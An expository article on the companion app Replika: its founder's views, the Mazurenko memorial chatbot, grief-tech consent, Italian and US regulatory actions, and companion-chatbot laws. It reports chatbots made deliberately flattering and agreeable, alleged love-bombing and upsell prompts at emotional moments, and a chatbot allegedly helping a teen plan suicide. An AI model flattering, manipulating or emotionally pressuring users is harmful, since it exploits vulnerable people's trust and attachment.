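Luka also made two smaller apps. Blush is a dating simulator in which users match with various AI characters, so its format is closer to Character.AI's than to Replika's single companion. Tomo is a wellness app with an AI guide. In October 2025, after both had come out, Kuyda still described Replika to Rödder as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one", even though the two apps had nominally moved romance and self-help out of it.

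### Will companions and assistants separate?

Replika's largest competitor may be ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't design as a companion. Kuyda thinks people turn to ChatGPT for company partly because it is the AI they have heard of, and she expects this competition to fade. In May 2025 she predicted that people would have one AI for work and another for the rest of life. In her view, the work AI should wait for instructions, while the other should get in touch unprompted and know what is going on in its user's life. By August she was predicting that the two kinds of product would be fully separate by 2030 and that most people would use both.

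Kuyda's plans for Replika blur the distinction between companions and assistants. In early 2024 she said that a perfect husband or wife would also help you find a job and choose presents for the family, and that Replika should do the same. By October 2025 Luka was testing a version that could read a user's email, calendar and purchases. Such a companion would do much of an assistant's work and differ from an assistant mainly in its manner.

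People also become attached to assistants. Thousands of ChatGPT users mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, argue that the same model can feel like a tool in one interface and like somebody in another. Borges built an assistant called Liv on Anthropic's Claude, gave it a face and a phone number, and added it to group chats with friends. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one assistant, its builder and twelve interviews. Still, if a name and a place in the group chat are enough to make people treat an assistant as a person, selling companions separately won't stop people from becoming attached to assistants.

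Kuyda also defends the split on safety grounds. She argues that ChatGPT is more dangerous when it agrees with a false belief, because people trust it as an oracle, whereas Replika's users are told that it is there for company and emotional support. Chail's conversations with Replika before the break-in at Windsor Castle count against this. Kuyda blames that exchange on a model that was too agreeable. Luka had deliberately made early versions shower users with affection, to make up for how stupid they were. When OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, it reminded her of Replika in about 2021. The two companies may have made the same mistake independently.

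### How Luka made the Mazurenko chatbot

Kuyda's influence is easier to trace in grief tech, the business of using a dead person's data to comfort the bereaved. *Speak, Memory* (Newton, 2016), a feature in *The Verge*, describes how Luka made its chatbot of Roman Mazurenko. Luka already had a neural network that answered questions about restaurants, and its engineers had tried for fun to imitate characters from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*. In February 2016, three months after Mazurenko's death, Kuyda asked them to build a Russian network, which they trained on more than 30 million lines of ordinary Russian text.

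Kuyda then copied hundreds of her exchanges with Mazurenko from the messaging app Telegram, leaving out a few that seemed too personal. Ten friends and family members, including his parents, also agreed to contribute. The collection came to more than 8,000 lines. The first version was a selection model, which looked for a message Mazurenko had written that would fit as a reply. When it found none, it used generic Russian, and only a small percentage of its replies were his own words. Luka later switched to a generative model, which could recombine pieces of his messages into new sentences.

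Kuyda tested the chatbot by asking who its best friend was. It answered, "Don't show your insecurities," and she thought it sounded like Roman Mazurenko. On 24 May 2016 she announced the chatbot on Facebook. Anyone who downloaded Luka's app could talk to it in Russian or English, and hundreds did.

Four friends told Kuyda that the project disturbed them and refused to use it. Another friend, Vasily Esmanov, wrote that she had rushed it and that Mazurenko deserved a memorial, "but not this kind". Mazurenko's father found it hard to read replies from a program, especially when they were wrong. His mother defended the program: "They continued Roman's life and saved ours." She told Newton that she was learning new things about her son.

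Several users let Kuyda read anonymised logs of their chats with the Mazurenko chatbot. They told it that they missed him or talked about their troubles at work. She concluded that the chatbot's main purpose was to listen, and she took this idea into Replika.

### A precedent for grief tech

The idea of such a chatbot predated Kuyda's. In "Be Right Back", a 2013 episode of *Black Mirror*, a widowed woman subscribes to a service that uses her partner's online messages to imitate him. A year later the entrepreneur Marius Ursache proposed a similar service, Eterni.me, but it had not launched by the time Newton wrote. Kuyda contributed a working example, modeled on a real, named person whose family was grieving.

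Writers have continued to cite Mazurenko's case. Sisto's *Chatting With the Dead* opens with his death, and so does at least one academic article on griefbots, as scholars often call memorial chatbots. Alta's article *Virtual Immortality* cites the case and also quotes James Vlahos, who founded HereAfter AI, one of the better-known companies in the field.

James Vlahos seems to have had the idea for his chatbot independently of Kuyda, although journalists tell their stories together. According to *James Vlahos of Hereafter AI Discusses Avatars That Preserve the Memories* (2020), reporting on a talking Barbie doll in 2015 revived his old interest in chatbots and led him to build a "Dadbot" of his father, who had advanced cancer. In his own account, republished as VRROOM's *A Son's Race To Give His Dad Virtual Immortality*, he was already recording his father's memories in May 2016, the month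 Kuyda announced her chatbot. He founded Hereafter AI, a leading example of grief tech, in 2019.

General language models later made it easy to imitate a person, so users needed a precedent even less. Eight years after his former fiancée died, one man read about a chatbot website called Project December and used it that same month to talk to a simulation of her. University of Georgia's *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive* describes another man, Anthony, who built a chatbot of his cousin and tried to reproduce the cousin's accent. Almost two years after the death, Anthony and the chatbot still "talk" about dating and the cousin's blues band.

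### Consent and grief

The Cambridge ethicist Tomasz Hollanek told the Polish news agency PAP that nobody can obtain consent from the dead, and that a chatbot may speak in a person's name without their approval (Polskie Radio, 2025). *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) distinguishes the person whose data goes into the chatbot, the people who hold that data, and the people who talk to the result. In 2016 the data was Mazurenko's, Kuyda and the other contributors held it, and anyone with Luka's app could talk to the chatbot. The contributors and users agreed to take part, but Mazurenko had no say.

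Everyone Newton asked thought that Mazurenko would have been delighted with the chatbot. His own proposals give this some support. In the last summer of his life, he had proposed a new kind of cemetery and written about people's wish to preserve their "virtual identity". But he had not agreed to let strangers read his private remarks. When asked about his struggling start-up, the chatbot called it "a piece of shit". Recording people while they are alive, as Vlahos did, answers much of this objection because they can decide what to leave behind, but it doesn't help relatives who never wanted the chatbot.

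The other worry is that a chatbot prolongs grief. Dima Ustinov, who was with Mazurenko when the car hit him, warned that misusing one "enables people to hide from their grief". After watching "Be Right Back", which ends with the imitation locked in an attic, Kuyda wondered whether her chatbot was a way of letting go or "just having a dead person in your attic". Within a year, though, she felt more at peace, and compared using it to sending a message in a bottle. Lottie Hayton, who tried chatbots of both her dead parents, was glad to recognise her father's voice and her mother's smile. But the ways the chatbots differed from her parents distressed her, and she stopped using them to spend more time on her friendships. These stories can't show whether chatbots prolong grief or whether people with prolonged grief keep using them.

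### Why Kuyda won't sell them

In 2016 Kuyda called memorial chatbots "definitely the future". When The Cognitive Revolution asked in early 2024 whether Replika might offer them, she said she opposed letting people make "uncanny clones" of the dead. She said the Mazurenko chatbot had been an art project and "a love letter to my friend".

Her reasons are practical as well as moral. One question is whether a chatbot of someone who died at 75 after ten years of Alzheimer's disease should imitate that person at 75 or at 25. Mazurenko had talked to her quite differently from how he talked to his mother, so a single imitation was bound to be wrong for somebody. Whoever builds the chatbot also imposes one version of the dead person on everybody else who loved them. Kuyda said she would be very sad if a stranger did this to someone she had lost. She still had no answers to these questions, and thought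 a company that got such a product wrong would be making "a very expensive mistake".

Replika does not imitate the dead, though many people assume it does because of its origin story. Kuyda's first plan was closer to grief tech than the finished app is. In 2016 she told Newton that Replika would ask its users questions, learn to text like them, and continue to exist after they died.

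## Replika's place in the rules for companion chatbots

Kuyda thinks companies that make AI companions should develop their own standards with researchers. "What can regulation really do?" she asked in the interview with Rödder. "It can ban things." If legislators wanted to ban companions, she said, they would have to start with pornography and video games. But she accepted that apps must have filters for suicide, self-harm and hate speech, and that founders, not users, are responsible for safety.

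Kuyda particularly dislikes identity checks, because companies would have to store people's government IDs alongside very private data. This is a serious objection to collecting IDs but a weaker one to other ways of checking age. Rödder pointed out that Luka was also thinking of connecting Replika to users' calendars and credit cards. Kuyda replied that the company doesn't store card details.

Critics doubt that companies will hold back a product that earns money from attachment, and Replika gives them a good example. According to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, Luka started checking users' ages only after the regulator had moved to block the app.

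### Italy's order and fine

The Garante's order, dated 2 February 2023 and announced the next day, relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Press reports had described tests in which Replika gave children wholly unsuitable replies. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said outright that they were under age. Luka also needed a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for using people's data, but its privacy policy did not make clear what that basis was. A contract could not be the basis for using children's data, because Italian law does not let minors enter into contracts of this kind.

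Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety. In its order, the Garante also said these features could increase the risks to vulnerable people, but it cited no evidence for this, and none of the violations it later established concerned mood. Kuyda presents the same features as the reason to have a companion.

The order took effect immediately and covered everyone in Italy, so Luka shut out adults as well as children. This fits Kuyda's complaint that regulation mainly bans things, but in June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met six conditions. They included an age gate (a screen that asks for a date of birth), a waiting period to stop rejected children from entering another date, and a way for users to report inappropriate replies. Luka wrote in July that it had complied.

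Kuyda had told Reuters that the February 2023 removal of erotic roleplay had nothing to do with the Italian order. Yet on 31 March, a week after Kuyda gave older customers the feature back, Luka wrote to the Garante asking it to lift the order, and listed refusing sexual conversations to new users among the steps it had taken. The letter shows that Luka was willing to present the restriction to the regulator as a response to the order, though it doesn't prove that the order prompted the original removal.

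The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) established three violations, all as of 2 February 2023:

- Luka had not specified which legal basis covered which use of personal data, and had given none for developing its language model.
- Its privacy policy was incomplete, misleading in places and available only in English.
- It had no way of checking users' ages. Luka had claimed that the app had an age gate before the order, but the Garante found none.

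Luka filed no defence against these charges. The Garante dropped a further charge, about children's consent, saying that Replika had never been offered to minors. But the Garante's order two years earlier had noted that Replika's terms let 13- to 17-year-olds use the app with a parent's permission.

Kuyda understated the Italian case when she told Rödder that it "has been resolved" and was mainly about "simple things" such as an age gate. In April 2025 the Garante found that a child could still register with a false age, enter their real date of birth afterwards and keep using the app. A child the age gate had turned away could also get in by opening a private browser window and giving another email address. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these flaws.

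The Garante's *AI*, a press statement from May 2025, announced the €5 million fine and a new investigation into how Luka trains its model. A year later the authority's website still described the decision as under appeal. Luka may have some reason for hope, since in March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI. That ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026), and it does not decide Luka's case. Luka had also raised a procedural objection, claiming that it had an office in the Netherlands and so came under the Dutch regulator. Luka gave no name, address or documents for the office, and the Garante rejected the claim.

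### The American complaint

On 28 January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka for deceptive and unfair practices. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the groups say that Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research, and advertised Replika as a language teacher and financial coach without showing that it worked as either. They also say that Luka invented testimonials and attached real people's social media handles to make them look genuine.

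Other allegations concern the app's design. In *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, Chow (2025) reports the groups' claim that tapping on a blurred "romantic" picture brings up a subscription offer. They say Replika also suggests upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments in a conversation. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, accuses companion apps of "love-bombing", or sending intimate messages early on to get people hooked.

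The allegations about advertising would be easier to prove, because the FTC could ask Luka for its clinical evidence and for the names of the people in the testimonials. The complaint also alleges that a humanlike design deceives users into unhealthy attachments, but many attached users know they are talking to software. To show that the design harms them, the FTC would need better evidence on dependence than researchers have so far produced.

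Replika did not answer *Time*'s requests for comment. Kuyda had told *The Washington Post* in 2024 that no company can "account for every single possible thing" people say in a chat, which is the closest thing to a response. That may be a fair answer to complaints about strange chatbot replies, but Luka itself chose its advertisements and subscription offers. The FTC appears to have taken no public action on the complaint. Chow doubted from the start that it would, because the agency's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued against regulating people's emotional responses.

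Two other American interventions were milder. In February 2024, Mozilla's privacy review *Replika* (2024) gave the app the warning label "Privacy Not Included". In April 2025, US senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to Luka, Character.AI and Chai to ask how they protected young users.

Attention then moved away from Replika. Two of the three groups behind the Replika complaint also signed the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a June complaint against Character.AI and Meta. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) welcomed the inquiry the FTC opened in September into chatbots' effects on young people. The agency demanded information from seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, but not from Luka.

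### The deaths that moved legislators

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to a press release from Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, Garcia then campaigned for the bill, testifying at several hearings and appearing with him at a press conference.

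The documents behind the law treat the two apps differently. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis written for an April hearing, quotes at length from Setzer's last conversations and describes a 17-year-old Character.AI user who began to cut himself. The analysis mentions Replika in a warning about addictive AI, where it quotes *MIT Technology Review* as saying that the app "was born from an attempt to resurrect a deceased best friend", a reference to Kuyda's story about Mazurenko.

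*Companion chatbots* (July 2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, names Replika and Character.AI as examples of apps that companies explicitly market as companions. Replika helped legislators explain what a companion chatbot was, but their reason to act was Setzer's death in Florida, which Padilla cites in the document when he explains why the state needs a law.

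Adam Raine, a teenager, died by suicide in April 2025. His family says ChatGPT helped him plan it, and they sued OpenAI in August. The California Senate had already passed SB 243 by 28 votes to 5, so the Raine case cannot explain why Padilla introduced the bill. It may have helped the bill through the Assembly, which approved it by 59 to 1 in September.

When Rödder raised the two deaths, Kuyda knocked three times on the table. She said nothing like that had happened with Replika, though she couldn't guarantee that it never would, and called the deaths "big warning signs". The Garante's 2025 decision, however, refers to cases of self-harm that foreign media linked to "the chatbot". It does not describe the cases, so they are hard to weigh against her statement.

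### What the laws require

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet "a user's social needs" and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell people that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and regularly remind the user to take a break.

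New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that the companion is not human. Its definition closely fits Replika, since it covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Other companions do the same, so this doesn't show that legislators had Replika in mind.

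Of these duties, the one to keep sexual material away from minors most plausibly answers a problem first seen with Replika. The Garante acted on that problem in February 2023, a year before Setzer died. California did less about it than Italy, because its duties to minors depend on the company knowing a user's age, whereas the Garante made Luka ask users their age. The procedures for suicidal thoughts come more clearly from the Character.AI case. Replika was already referring users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines in 2021, so the law required something Luka had done voluntarily.

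The idea of requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines predates the rules for companion chatbots. California already required this of some bots that try to sell things or influence votes, and the EU's AI Act has required it of chatbots generally since August 2026, unless it is obvious that the user is talking to a machine. Disclosure does little for users who are attached to Replika. Kuyda says that Replika tells users it is an AI, and the people who mourned their companions in February 2023 knew that those companions were AI.

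California nearly adopted a rule much closer to Kuyda's own concerns. The bill's March 2025 version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from "encouraging increased engagement" or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. This might have covered the experience points Replika has awarded for chatting, and the emotional pressure that Harvard researchers found when users said goodbye. The provision also resembles Kuyda's warning in her TED talk against designing companions for engagement, although nothing suggests that Padilla took the idea from her.

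Legislators dropped that rule before the final vote, along with independent audits. They also narrowed the requirement for reminders every three hours, which the March version applied to all users. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the September text, mentions the reminders as a duty towards users the company knows are minors. Companies must report how often they referred users to crisis services. The March version would instead have required them to count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself. The state would have learned far more about the chatbots from those counts.

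California's next bill, SB 1119, is also about children. The Senate had passed it 39 to 0 before an Assembly committee took it up in July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

### What protects adults

Most of Replika's users are adults, and these laws do little to protect them from emotional dependence. California's law gives adults the suicide procedure and a notice that the chatbot is artificial if it might mislead them into thinking otherwise. The GDPR lets regulators punish a company for using data without a legal basis, but a company with a flawless privacy policy could still make its users dependent. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but a regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the harm, and the evidence on companions is still limited.

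One reason for caution is that adults may reasonably want a relationship that a legislator finds sad. Another is that the randomised trial of Replika found no average effect on loneliness. A rule against particular tactics, such as making users feel guilty for leaving, would avoid most of these problems because nobody would have to decide how much attachment is too much.

China's internet regulator went furthest on dependence in its December 2025 draft rules. The rules would have companies watch for emotional dependence, intervene when they find it, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. To do this, a company would have to monitor its users' feelings closely, which raises the same privacy problem Kuyda raised when she objected to ID checks.

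The same draft would require companies to give notice before withdrawing a feature, which Luka failed to do in February 2023. SB 243 has no such rule, although Padilla introduced the bill two years after the Replika case. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital content, a company that makes a service significantly worse must warn its customers and let them cancel free of charge, unless it lets them keep the old version. Users can also request a copy of their data under the GDPR, but neither that nor a refund would have restored Travis Butterworth's Replika, Lily Rose.

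Regulators can cause such losses too. The Garante's first order made no exception for adults who already had a companion, and Luka cut off everyone in Italy. A regulator that blocks a companion app to protect children could give existing adult users time to prepare, or let them keep access while the company fixes its age checks.

For now, people who rely on a companion depend mostly on the company's goodwill. Since 2023, Luka has let some users keep older versions of their companions, but it can stop doing so at any time.
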